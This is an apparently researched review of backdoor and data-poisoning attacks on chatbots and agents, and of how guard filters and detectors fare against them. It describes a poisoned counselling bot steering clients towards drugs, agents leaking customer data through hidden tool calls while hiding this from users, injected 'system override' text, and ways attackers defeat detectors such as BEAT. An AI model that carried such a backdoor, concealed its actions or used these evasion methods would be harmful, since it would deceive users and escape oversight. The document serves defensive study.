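| Open-ended steering | A reply guides the client towards assessment, therapy or medication | 87.06% | 85.71% |

Llama Guard stopped 37 of the 113 successful immediate recommendations (33%) and 22 of the 89 successful three-turn attacks (25%). With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. In the open-ended version, where the percentages count replies rather than whole conversations, it stopped fewer than 2% of the successful replies.

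One method of retraining the backdoored model for safety made almost no difference. Another left the immediate, three-turn and open-ended attacks with success rates of 51%, 49% and 77%, making it a slightly better defense than Llama Guard. The researchers used English examples for the retraining, although the chatbot operated in Chinese.

### Why most of the replies got through

The immediate recommendation is the easiest of the three to recognise because the fault is visible in a single reply, where a chatbot recommends a prescription drug to someone it cannot examine. Llama Guard has a category for specialised advice, including medical advice, which may explain why it caught a third of these replies. Xia and colleagues do not report which categories it flagged.

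In the open-ended version, most replies contain no such fault. Suggesting that a desperate person see a doctor, or ask about medication at a first appointment, is often good advice. The harm comes from the chatbot repeatedly returning to the subject, even after the client has said no, because somebody planted that goal in it. Llama Guard was given only the client's latest message and the chatbot's reply, so it could not detect that the client had turned down medication three messages earlier.

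The guard's job was also harder because the conversations were in Chinese, which is not one of the eight languages Llama Guard 3 supports, and the researchers did not translate them. They describe the guard as a generic baseline, not a filter suited to Chinese counselling. They ran this test on only one of their two models and one of their two datasets. The attacks worked about as well in English in a separate experiment, but that experiment had no filter, so it is unknown whether Llama Guard would have caught more of them in English.

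The success rates with the filter also don't show how a whole conversation would go, because the researchers only checked which replies in finished conversations the guard would have blocked. They did not replace a blocked reply with a refusal and let the conversation continue. A desperate client who receives "I can't help with that" might leave, or might ask again and get the recommendation. The researchers also don't report how many ordinary counselling replies the guard would have blocked. A filter that stopped a third of the drug recommendations would be less attractive if it also interrupted many harmless sessions.

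The model judges seem to have applied their instructions fairly well. Two people rechecked a sample of 40 cases from each attack and agreed with the judges on all 40 immediate recommendations and on about 96% of the decisions for the other two versions. But GPT-4o had also helped write the poisoned dialogues, so it may have favoured replies in a style like its own.

A larger problem with the open-ended figures is that the judges were asked to count any reply that guided the client towards professional help as a successful attack, and an unpoisoned counselling model gives such replies too. To measure how often, the researchers had an unpoisoned version of the model write the next reply at each point in the same conversations. It gave a reply of the target type 59.65% of the time, against 87.06% for the poisoned model.

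The backdoor's own contribution is therefore closer to 27 percentage points than to 87. The poisoned model's lead fell from 56 points over the first three replies to 5 points over the last five. By then the poisoned model had filled the conversation history with talk of treatment, and the unpoisoned model probably continued the subject. The comparison is slightly uneven, because GPT-4o judged the poisoned model's replies and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the unpoisoned model's.

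Many of the replies that Llama Guard passed in the open-ended attack were acceptable ones that an unpoisoned counsellor might have written, so its result there is less of a classification failure than it first appears.

### Screening the training data instead

A developer can also use a guard before training, to remove bad examples from the data. Xia and colleagues tested this with Qwen3Guard, the Alibaba guard that did much better than Llama Guard 4 in *BELLS-O*. The guard classified each of the counsellor's replies together with everything before it, and the researchers discarded the whole dialogue if any reply was labelled unsafe.

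Qwen3Guard removed 3 of 500 dialogues (0.6%) for the immediate attack, 2 of 500 (0.4%) for the three-turn attack and 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) for the open-ended attack. Two filters based on lists of forbidden words removed none. The dialogues for the immediate attack were reconstructed by adding the same drug recommendation to 500 ordinary conversations.

This result makes it less likely that Llama Guard performed poorly because it saw only part of the conversation. Qwen3Guard saw the full history, comes from a developer that works in Chinese, and still passed nearly everything. The researchers let through replies that it labelled "controversial". Counting those as unsafe might have removed more, but it might also have removed many honest dialogues, since real counsellors discuss medication too.

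Screening works much better when the poisoned examples are openly harmful. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on sets of 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned. They compared a new attack, whose training examples are all harmless, with five existing attacks that pair a trigger with harmful questions and answers. In some runs, they first used DuoGuard, a small guard model, to remove any example it scored above 5% risk.

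On Llama-3-8B, the five existing attacks produced harmful answers to between 64% and 75% of triggered requests when nobody screened the training data. After screening, they did so for between 1% and 17%, compared with 4% for a model trained only on clean data. The unscreened attacks also damaged the model's safety training so badly that it answered most harmful requests even without the trigger, which an ordinary safety test would have revealed.

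Screening with DuoGuard did not reduce the success of the harmless-looking attack, which worked on 79% of triggered requests without it and 87% with it. On the other three models, the attack succeeded 69% to 85% of the time after screening. The training examples taught the model to answer innocent questions willingly and step by step when the trigger was present. When the trigger later came with a harmful question, the model answered it the same way.

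DuoGuard correctly classified these examples as harmless. The harm appeared only after training, when the model combined its new habit with knowledge it already had. The test requests came from a standard collection of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o classified the answers as harmful from their text. An output filter could therefore catch harm that the data filter could not, although Kong and colleagues did not test one.

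An output filter doesn't give defenders a second chance to catch the counselling attack, because the finished chatbot's replies to clients look like acceptable counselling, just as the training dialogues did.

### Which payloads a list of hazards covers

A content filter can detect a payload when the text alone breaks one of the filter's rules. Weapon instructions, malicious code and streams of abuse do this, as does a known secret if the operator adds a rule for it.

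Needless refusals are hard for an output filter to catch, because healthy models also refuse requests many times a day. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for signs of the backdoors they had planted, it struggled with the one that made the model turn down reasonable requests. Defences that work on the model itself have an advantage here, because the refusals hardly vary. The method that replaces suspicious words cut this attack's success rate from 84% to 0.09%, but only halved the rate for the backdoor that produces prohibited answers.

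Slanted advice is hard to catch for a similar reason. No single paragraph shows that the model takes the same side every time on someone else's behalf. Such backdoors work much more reliably with some triggers than with others. On Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues got slanted text in 13% of trials when the trigger was a date and in 91% when they combined three triggers.

Llama Guard's list of hazards also leaves out some false statements, such as wrong answers to school exercises. When Xia and colleagues moved their attack from counselling to mathematics tutoring, the poisoned tutor endorsed a student's wrong solution in 75 of 76 test problems.

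A more accurate classifier with the same list would still miss these cases, because the list does not include one-sided opinions, wrong sums or a counsellor who keeps changing the subject. Qwen3Guard is the better classifier of openly harmful replies, yet it removed almost none of the counselling dialogues.

Adding the attacker's goal to the filter's list would help only if unpoisoned models rarely do the same thing. In the open-ended attack, the goal is to guide clients towards professional help. If a filter flagged every reply that did this and no others, it would flag 87% of the poisoned model's replies in the study and 60% of the unpoisoned model's. That many false positives would make the chatbot useless, and the filter would block advice that some clients badly need.

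A counselling service could use a narrower rule that forbids its chatbot to name any prescription drug, and enforce it with a list of drug names in ordinary code. This would have blocked every successful case of the other two attacks, the immediate recommendation and the three-turn attack, because either attack counted as successful only if it named a drug. The rule would have interfered little with normal use, since the unpoisoned model named no antidepressant in any of the 134 test conversations. But the operator would have had to think of the rule beforehand, without knowing what the attackers wanted.

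The same rule would do little against the open-ended attack, which can steer a client for 15 replies without naming a drug. An operator could instead have a guard read the whole conversation and flag a counsellor who brings up a treatment again after the client has declined it. Xia and colleagues did not test such a rule. It would also cover only treatment, so the operator would need another rule to catch a backdoor that steered clients towards a particular app or away from their families.

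## What happens when the backdoored model can act?

An agent can do harm through its tool calls while everything it writes to the user looks normal. In an example from Boisvert and colleagues, a customer asks an online shop's agent to check the address on her account. The agent looks up a customer record that ends with a short privacy notice, which triggers the backdoor. The agent copies a name, address, email address, payment details and order numbers into a call to a tool named send_data_to_url. It then finishes an order change and reports it to the customer without mentioning the leak.

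A guard that checks only the agent's replies would find nothing wrong, so something has to check the call. An address is not harmful content, so this check can't just look for prohibited text. It has to distinguish sending the address to a courier, which is part of the shop's work, from leaking it to a stranger. To do that, a guard may need to know what the customer asked for, what the agent has already done and where the shop allows customer data to go.

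### The parts of LlamaFirewall

Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 to protect agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a final layer of defence made up of separate scanners. An operator can switch each scanner on or off, so two systems that run LlamaFirewall may check for very different things.

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that checks text entering the agent, whether from the user, a web page or a tool. It looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the agent in material it will read. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million weights. On a private Meta dataset, it caught 97.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

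AlignmentCheck uses a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to compare the agent's written reasoning and tool calls with the user's goal, and LlamaFirewall stops the agent if they have drifted from that goal. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page, the check covers the whole record of the task so that it can catch steps that look harmless on their own. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Chennabasappa and colleagues call it "still experimental".

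CodeShield scans the agent's code, without running it, for insecure patterns such as database queries that include a user's input unchecked, which lets the user insert commands. Meta's *CodeShield* page lists eight programming languages and more than 50 kinds of weakness. A quick scan settles about 90% of cases, and a slower one handles the rest in roughly a third of a second. Chennabasappa and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a true positive rate of 79%, so few of CodeShield's warnings are false, but it misses about a fifth of the insecure code. It might catch a backdoor that inserts common security flaws, though an attacker could choose a flaw that its rules don't cover.

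Meta also tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without it and 1.7% with Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck running together. AlignmentCheck alone achieved most of this reduction, lowering the rate to 2.9% according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026).

These attacks arrived in text the agent read, and none relied on a backdoor. The difference matters most for Prompt Guard 2, because a backdoor trigger does not have to contain an instruction. The privacy notice in the shop example only mentions data-protection laws and gives a reference number. AlignmentCheck has a better chance of catching a triggered backdoor because it examines the agent's actions. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an AI travel agent that reads a web page with hidden orders to send the user's chat history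 to an outside server. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the orders, AlignmentCheck has to stop the agent before it sends the request.

### How Boisvert and colleagues built their agents

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues put guards around agents that they had backdoored themselves, using three of the routes described earlier. The first was to directly poison the sessions that a developer fine-tunes on. The second was to backdoor a base model that the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. The third was to poison the environment by hiding instructions in a web page or tool, which mislead the teacher agent that produces the sessions.

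The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses a company's tools to serve a simulated customer, with 115 test tasks set in a shop and 25 at an airline. In WebArena, an agent works through websites, for example to find the details of an order in a shop's admin pages. They used a version of WebArena with 165 tasks.

On τ-Bench the payload sent the customer's data to an outside server, and on WebArena it sent the goal the user had given the agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent the information to the attacker's address. For direct poisoning on WebArena, the trigger was a passage about website accessibility, which the researchers hid in the page so that the agent would read it but a person would not see it.

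The attack's success rate rose suddenly as the number of poisoned examples grew. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, the rate first rose above zero at 225 examples and reached 99% at 454. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and 99.7% on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-weight versions, so larger models were not safer.

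Fine-tuning on sessions from the poisoned environment raised the share of τ-Bench tasks that the 7-billion-weight model completed from 23% to 44%, so a developer who measured only performance would have seen an improvement. The leak did not interfere with the task. In a separate WebArena test, the payload was to go to a website the attacker chose. That attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which an operator would probably notice.

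### With the guards running

Boisvert and colleagues ran LlamaFirewall and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 around the finished agents. Each guard checked the agent's observations and chosen actions, and the system ended the task as soon as the guard flagged anything. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Benchmark and agent | How the backdoor got in | No guard | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
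|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Direct poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | Poisoned environment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | Direct poisoning | 100% | 93.94% | 95.15% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned environment | 91.65% | 84.55% | 92.73% |

The researchers had switched on three parts of LlamaFirewall: Prompt Guard 2, CodeShield and a scan for hidden characters. AlignmentCheck, the one part that compares actions with the user's goal, was off, so the figures show how the agents behaved without it. CodeShield had little to detect, since a call that sends a customer's address contains no insecure code. Granite Guardian was checking for jailbreaks, unethical behaviour and harm, and a routine-looking data transfer doesn't clearly fall under any of these.

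In the poisoned-environment test on WebArena, LlamaFirewall prevented about one leak in thirteen. The reduction is larger than the margin of error, but some or all of it may have come from false alarms rather than from detecting leaks. Any flag ended the task, so an early false alarm would have kept the agent from reaching the trigger.

LlamaFirewall made a larger difference in one other setting, where the researchers gave airline tasks to agents trained on poisoned shop sessions. With half of the training data poisoned, the 3-billion-weight agent leaked data in 55% of trials without LlamaFirewall and 37% with it. This agent's backdoor had carried over only partly to the airline tasks, which may have made it easier to disrupt. The backdoor carried over much more strongly in the 7-billion-weight agent, and LlamaFirewall did not reduce that agent's attack success rate at any level of poisoning.

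### Screening the training sessions

The researchers also tried to catch the poisoned sessions before training. They ran four guard models over the data and counted how many malicious actions each one flagged.

| Guard | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.9% |
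| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.99% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.8% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 4.3% | 69.3% | 9.7% | 0.0–6.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 7.46% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 20.8% | 6.0–51.8% |

Qwen3Guard had caught 96% of harmful responses in *BELLS-O*, but these sessions contained no prohibited text, so its near-total failure here has little to do with how well it recognises such text.

gpt-oss-safeguard seemed to do better, but it also flagged about half of the harmless τ-Bench data because customers in that benchmark routinely give addresses and card numbers. It often flagged an innocent message and passed the one that contained the attack, which the researchers counted as a miss. This guard has no built-in hazard list, so a policy that named the permitted destinations for customer data might have changed the result.

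AprielGuard's 69.3% is the exception. The sessions from the poisoned web environment still contained the hidden instructions that had misled the teacher agent, including repeated alerts in capital letters telling AI agents to "register" their goal at a certain address. AprielGuard detected most of these and flagged no harmless web data.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even this would not have been enough. Of the 1,242 poisoned web examples, about 380 would have remained after screening, more than the 225 at which the attack first had any effect. The argument is plausible, but 380 is still below the 454 at which the attack worked almost every time, and nobody trained an agent on the remaining examples to test it. Their case is stronger for τ-Bench, where the guard that caught the most would have left 158 of 200 poisoned examples, and 100 had been enough in the direct-poisoning test.

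### Further training leaves the backdoor in place

A developer who downloads a backdoored base model will usually train it further, but this may not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on clean data. For τ-Bench they used up to 5,000 examples, nearly all from a general collection of tool calls. For WebArena they used the original training data with every poisoned example removed, which should have given the agent many chances to relearn the right behaviour. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, while the agents at first got better at their ordinary tasks.

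These agents were trained on data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena, so their backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. The researchers also tested reinforcement learning on an agent whose training data was 5% poisoned, which is more realistic. The agent practised on 200 clean shop tasks and received a reward for each one it completed. After three rounds, it completed 45% of tasks, up from 35%, but the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

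This is because the trigger never appeared during training, so the agent never leaked anything that could be penalised. Even if it had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have earned the full reward. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps instead, but they did not test this.

Other defences that alter the model have also failed on agents. In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) backdoored agents that operate a phone from screenshots, using the app icon in an ordinary notification as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and withstood eight defences, including one that removes less important parts of the network. A scanner for incoming text would not help much either, because the trigger is a picture.

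### Filters that check only what comes back

A filter's position can matter more than its accuracy. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied agents that store details about their users and can search the web. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 20 billion weights, to leak those details when a question contained certain everyday terms from the user's field. For someone who streams video games, the trigger might be the names of two common streaming tools in the same question. When triggered, the agent looked up the user's stored profile, encoded it and sent it out in a web request that resembled a search.

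The payload appeared in more than 94% of triggered trials for every model and subject. With triggers of two or more words, it appeared for at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

Zhang and Pei tested two widely used toolkits, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the open-source LLM Guard, by having them check the search results returned to the agent. The researchers compared two ways the attacker's server could use those results to draw more information out of the user. One was to add an explicit request for details such as the user's location. The other was to put a hint in a factual passage, for example by mentioning that connection speeds vary by region.

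A ranking system dropped the less relevant results before either toolkit checked them. Of those that remained, NeMo Guardrails stopped about 39% of the open requests and about 2% of the passages with hints. LLM Guard stopped about 59% and 8%, respectively. When the server returned useful information without trying to learn more, at least 98.8% of its results got through.

Even a perfect filter in that position would not have prevented the first leak, because the user's data left in the outgoing request and the filters examined only the reply. The experiment therefore did not test how well either toolkit would judge a tool call, but it shows that an operator can install a well-known guard and still leave outgoing requests unchecked.

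The later replies could make the leak worse. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker would collect about 7.8 of ten profile details over five turns if the user always cooperated, and about 2.6 if the attack had an even chance of ceasing to work at each turn. They calculated these figures from the rates above and did not run the conversations with real people. To stop the leak itself, they recommend, but did not test, checking outgoing calls for long unreadable strings and data from the agent's memory, and limiting which tools and servers the agent may use.

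### Detectors made for chatbots

Some defences for chatbots look for signs of a backdoor in the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A backdoored chatbot may assign unusually high probabilities to the words of its payload, which a detector can spot by comparing them with those from a reference model. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BackdoorAgent* on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites and made driving decisions.

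Words belonging to the attack had just slightly higher probabilities on average, and the gap varied from task to task, even when the attack controlled what the agent did. The detector did only modestly better than guessing. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent's plans, retrieved documents and tool results weaken this signal, because the harmful step may come long after the trigger and among many normal steps.

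The choice of attacks may also explain the result, since most of those in the study did not involve tampered weights. The researchers placed triggers in the agent's plans, its stored memory or the results of its tools, and many of the models were commercial ones whose weights they could not change. A detector that looks for traces of poisoned training would have little to find in those cases. Feng and colleagues call the test preliminary. Its result is a reason to be cautious about reusing chatbot detectors, but it does not establish that they fail on agents with a trained-in backdoor.

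In their main experiments, as in *Malice in Agentland*, compromised agents often still did their jobs well. In one attack on a coding agent's memory, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 88% of triggered trials. It still solved 76% of its problems, compared with 78% without an attack.

### Is missing context the reason?

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the guards failed because they analysed inputs and outputs in isolation, although whether an action is harmful depends on the user's goal and on earlier steps. In the shop example, nothing in the customer's address marks it as stolen, but a guard that also had access to her request, which was only about her account, could detect that answering it didn't require sending the address to an outside server.

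The experiments don't isolate this cause, however. Boisvert and colleagues did not run the same guard with and without the task history, and they did not use the part of LlamaFirewall that reads it. They also wrote instructions for using GPT-5 as a judge but report no results. In *BELLS-O*, the newer GPT-5.2 matched the best specialised guards at recognising harmful text, so a strong general-purpose model with the full task history would have been a useful comparison.

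Some of their results point to other causes. In the poisoned-environment tests, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself. On τ-Bench, it opened by announcing a system override and told the agent never to skip a certain "compliance" call. All the evidence was in one piece of text, and Prompt Guard 2 is designed to catch such text, yet the attack succeeded every time. AprielGuard recognised most of the hidden instructions in the web data, where each example was a single step. Context can't explain this difference, which probably depends more on what each developer trained its guard to recognise. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, points out that developers train most guards on an agent system's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between.

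A simple rule could also have caught the τ-Bench leak from a single call, because the call includes the destination and a shop knows which servers should receive customer data. The guards had no such rule, and Qwen3Guard's failure on the full counselling dialogues suggests that more context alone would not have given them one.

A guard therefore needs both the history and a standard to check the action against. A list of permitted destinations works for data leaks, if the operator thinks to write one beforehand. The user's request is more flexible, because it comes with every task and the operator does not have to predict the backdoor's payload.

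### Comparing actions with the request

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, tested a defence called ReAgent. At each step, ReAgent checks whether the agent's action matches the reasoning the agent has just written. When the task is finished, it reconstructs the user's request from the reasoning alone and compares this with the actual request.

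Suppose a user asks an agent to find the word "error" in a file, and a backdoor makes it delete files instead. If the agent writes that it is searching and then issues a delete command, the step-by-step comparison should catch the mismatch. If it writes that it needs to delete the files, the reconstructed request will mention deletion, which the user never asked for. An attacker who hides the payload from one comparison makes it easier to detect with the other.

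The researchers tested agents that managed files, edited databases and shopped online. In one database test with GPT-3.5, where the backdoor affected both the reasoning and the action, the attack got past ReAgent 4% of the time and past each of the other defences tested more than 90% of the time. Some of ReAgent's false alarms occurred because the reconstructed request did not quite match the original.

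This is evidence that comparing actions with the request can work against real backdoors, but the test was fairly easy. The payloads were blatant, such as deleting rows from a table that the user wanted to update. The comparison with the original request also comes only after the task is over, when the rows are already gone. ReAgent uses the backdoored model itself as the judge, on the assumption that it can still analyse its own behaviour, but an attacker who controls the training could try to teach it to approve the payload. A judge from another developer would avoid that risk.

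A later study did catch every malicious call. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a hidden tool call once a trigger appeared and to leave it out of their reply to the user. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), the trigger was the system date reaching a chosen year. From then on, the agent made the call the user needed and another that sent passwords and keys to the attacker. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

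Pallakonda and colleagues then built a monitor that checks tool calls as the agent runs, without access to the model. It caught all the malicious calls in their evaluation, with a false positive rate of 1.73%. The monitor did far better than any guard in *Malice in Agentland*, which shows that a backdoor can work reliably and give no sign of itself in conversation, yet still be easy to detect in the agent's actions.

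The result may not extend to other attacks. The payload copied the contents of the agent's environment, where systems often keep passwords, directly to outside storage. Few legitimate tasks require that, so the call is suspicious even without context. A leak that resembles a web search, like the one Zhang and Pei studied, would be harder to detect. Also, the same team designed both the attack and the monitor, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could look for a payload it misses.

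False alarms also add up over a long task. If the 1.73% false-alarm rate applies to each harmless call and the errors are independent, about 30% of tasks with 20 harmless calls would have at least one false alarm. An operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt all of these tasks needlessly. Checking only the calls that send data out or delete something would reduce the interruptions, but the monitor would miss any payloads in the calls it skips.

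## Can a filter look for the backdoor itself?

The filters described so far look for harm, such as a prohibited answer, a leaked address or an action the user never asked for. They can miss a payload whose harm nobody described beforehand. Another approach is to look for signs that a trigger is active, such as a sudden change in which requests the model complies with. Such a filter could in principle catch slanted advice as easily as a weapon recipe, but most existing methods still assume something about the payload.

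The signs of a backdoor that an operator can look for depend on their access to the model. Someone who rents a model through a company's interface can usually only send text and read the replies. Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. An operator who has the weights can also study them directly or examine the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply.

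### Attaching a test question to every prompt

*Probe before You Talk*, by Yi and colleagues, proposes BEAT, a defence against backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. BEAT needs only text. The operator first picks a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to break into a government database. The operator then sends the model each incoming prompt attached to the probe.

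The model still refuses the probe if the incoming prompt is ordinary, but usually answers it if the prompt contains the trigger. The operator discards these test replies, and blocks the prompt if the refusals have disappeared.

With *p* for the probe and *x* for the incoming prompt, the decision rule is:

flag *x* if D(replies to *p*, replies to *p* + *x*) > ε

D is the distance between the two sets of replies, and ε is a threshold that the operator chooses. BEAT samples ten replies for each set and stops each one after ten tokens, because a refusal normally shows in the opening words. A small language model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so replies with similar meanings are close together. D is the earth mover's distance, which for two sets of ten is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each reply in one set with a different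 reply in the other.

Suppose any two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a helpful answer are 0.9 apart. The model refuses all ten times when given the probe alone. With a harmless prompt attached, it refuses nine times and answers once, so D is (9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.18. With a triggered prompt attached, it refuses twice and answers eight times, so D is (2 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.74. A threshold of 0.4 would separate the two prompts.

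Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. They also tested it on five Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6%, and in a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini its AUROC was at least 99.5%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so random guessing would give 50%.

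At a 5% false positive rate, BEAT caught every triggered prompt in the main tests. Three older text-only defences, which look for out-of-place words or check whether small edits to the prompt change the reply, caught 20% to 76% of them on average, depending on the defence and the test.

An operator can set BEAT's threshold without any triggered examples. Yi and colleagues scored 100 harmless prompts and set the threshold so that 95 of them fell below it. BEAT then caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts and flagged 5% to 8% of harmless ones. If triggered prompts were rare, nearly all of BEAT's alarms would be false.

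Each request requires ten extra samples of ten tokens, or 100 tokens in total. The replies to the probe alone can be stored and reused. On Llama-3.1-8B, generating ten samples took 0.67 seconds as a batch and 2.78 seconds one after another. If an interface returns only one reply at a time, the check would need ten extra queries for every prompt.

### Backdoors that leave refusals alone

BEAT relies on the trigger changing how the model responds to a harmful request. If a trigger makes a chatbot praise one company's products, the chatbot will still refuse to break into a database, so D stays small. The same applies to the shop agent that copies a customer's address into a tool call. There is no reason to expect BEAT to detect either backdoor.

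Yi and colleagues accept this limit and argue that other backdoors matter less for commercial chatbots, because a wrong output affects at most the attacker, who typed the trigger. The counselling chatbot is a counterexample, since its trigger was a phrase a distressed client might use.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested BEAT on five backdoors, comparing it with their own defence. The table gives BEAT's true positive rate with the false positive rate set at 5%.

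| Backdoor | What the trigger does | Triggered prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Makes the model answer harmful requests | 100% |
| Denial of service | Makes the model write gibberish | 90% |
| Sleeper agent | Makes the model write insecure code | 1.5% |
| Clean-label jailbreak | Makes the model answer harmful requests, after training on harmless-looking examples | 0.8% |
| SHIP | Makes the model ignore an instruction to stay on one subject | 0.5% |

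BEAT caught most of the gibberish because D measures any change in the replies, and gibberish is as far from a refusal as a helpful answer is. Its failures on insecure code and SHIP are consistent with its assumption that a backdoor affects refusals, since neither payload does.

The clean-label result is harder to explain. That trigger raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 14% to 67%, so BEAT should have caught many of the triggered prompts. Flagging prompts at random would have caught 5%. Shen and colleagues do not explain the failure, but it shows that BEAT can miss a backdoor of the type it was built to detect.

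### Attackers who prepare for BEAT

Yi and colleagues also tested BEAT against attackers who knew how it worked. They used Llama-3.1-8B with a one-word trigger. BEAT's AUROC in that setting was 99.8% before the attackers adapted.

| What the attacker changes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spreads the harmful answer over two replies | 99.9% |
| Makes the trigger work on only one class of harmful request | 99.7% |
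| Limits how much the trigger changes the model's output | 99.7% to 80.0% |
| Uses instructions in the prompt to make replies open with a refusal | 88.6% |
| Trains the model to open with a refusal and then answer | 47.4% |
| Trains the model to keep refusing the operator's exact probe | 42.6% |

Limiting the change in output made the attack much less successful. The AUROC fell to 80.0% only when the attack success rate had dropped to 15%, compared with 60% at the weakest setting.

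BEAT failed completely when the backdoored model opened with a refusal, because the ten-token samples ended before the harmful answer began. Sampling 50 tokens restored the AUROC to 96.1% but used five times as many tokens. An attacker could respond with a longer refusal.

An attacker who knew the probe also defeated BEAT. Yi and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because an operator can keep the probe secret and change it at random. That seems a reasonable defense against an attacker who knows one probe, but they did not test BEAT against an attacker who had prepared the model for many likely probes.

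In a separate test, the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word. BEAT's AUROC was 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three, so several probes are worth considering where the extra computation is acceptable.

### Checking the reasoning

Some text-only defences check what a model writes before it answers or acts. ReAgent compares an agent's reasoning with its actions and with the user's request, and does not depend on refusals. Li and colleagues tested it on agents whose training data was 50% poisoned, with ordinary words as triggers. In the shopping test, the word "sneaker" made the agent buy Adidas sneakers.

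A trigger like this is hard to remove from the input. Li and colleagues tried having the agent rephrase each request before acting on it, but a rephrased request for sneakers still has to mention sneakers. ReAgent avoids this problem because it looks for an inconsistency rather than the trigger. It also has the agent explain each alarm so that a user can dismiss the false ones.

ReAgent relies on the suspect model to judge itself. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate guard for models that write out long chains of reasoning. The guard reads the question, the reasoning and the answer. It labels each reasoning step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, then identifies the first unsupported one.

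In one of their examples, a compliance agent decides to reject an applicant because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, then falsely cites a missing qualification as the reason. The rejection contains no prohibited text, so a content filter would pass it. TraceGuard should flag the step that claims the qualification is missing, because nothing in the application supports that claim.

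A version of TraceGuard with 4 billion weights had an average F1 score of 93.5 across three types of attack on reasoning, higher than that of a 20-billion-weight model without TraceGuard's training. It also worked on types of attack that were not in its training. Guo and colleagues ran 3,600 trials in which attackers could query the system repeatedly and adapt. The trained guards withstood these attacks substantially more often than the same models did before training.

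These methods need access to the reasoning, which many commercial interfaces hide or summarise. TraceGuard also works only if the payload leaves a flaw in what the model writes. If an agent reasons correctly about a customer's order and then makes an extra tool call that it never mentions, every written step could pass. ReAgent is more likely to catch the extra call because it compares the reasoning with the call.

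### Comparing probabilities with a second model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, built a filter on the unusually high probabilities that a backdoored model gives to the words of its payload. CleanGen runs a reference model beside the suspect one and calculates a score for each token:

suspicion score = probability from the suspect model ÷ probability from the reference model

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model then continues. Suppose the suspect model gives the next word of an advertisement a probability of 0.90. If the reference model gives that word 0.02, the score is 45 and CleanGen replaces it. If the reference model gives it 0.30, the score is 3 and the word stays.

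Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five published backdoors in models with 7 billion weights. It cut the success rate of a backdoor that slanted the model's opinions from 35% to 2%, and that of one that promoted a brand from 20% to 0%. A list of hazards covers these two payloads badly. CleanGen also cut the success rate of a backdoor that inserted a line of code from 45% to 0%, and those of two that produced harmful answers in conversation from 65% to 2% and from 77% to 3%.

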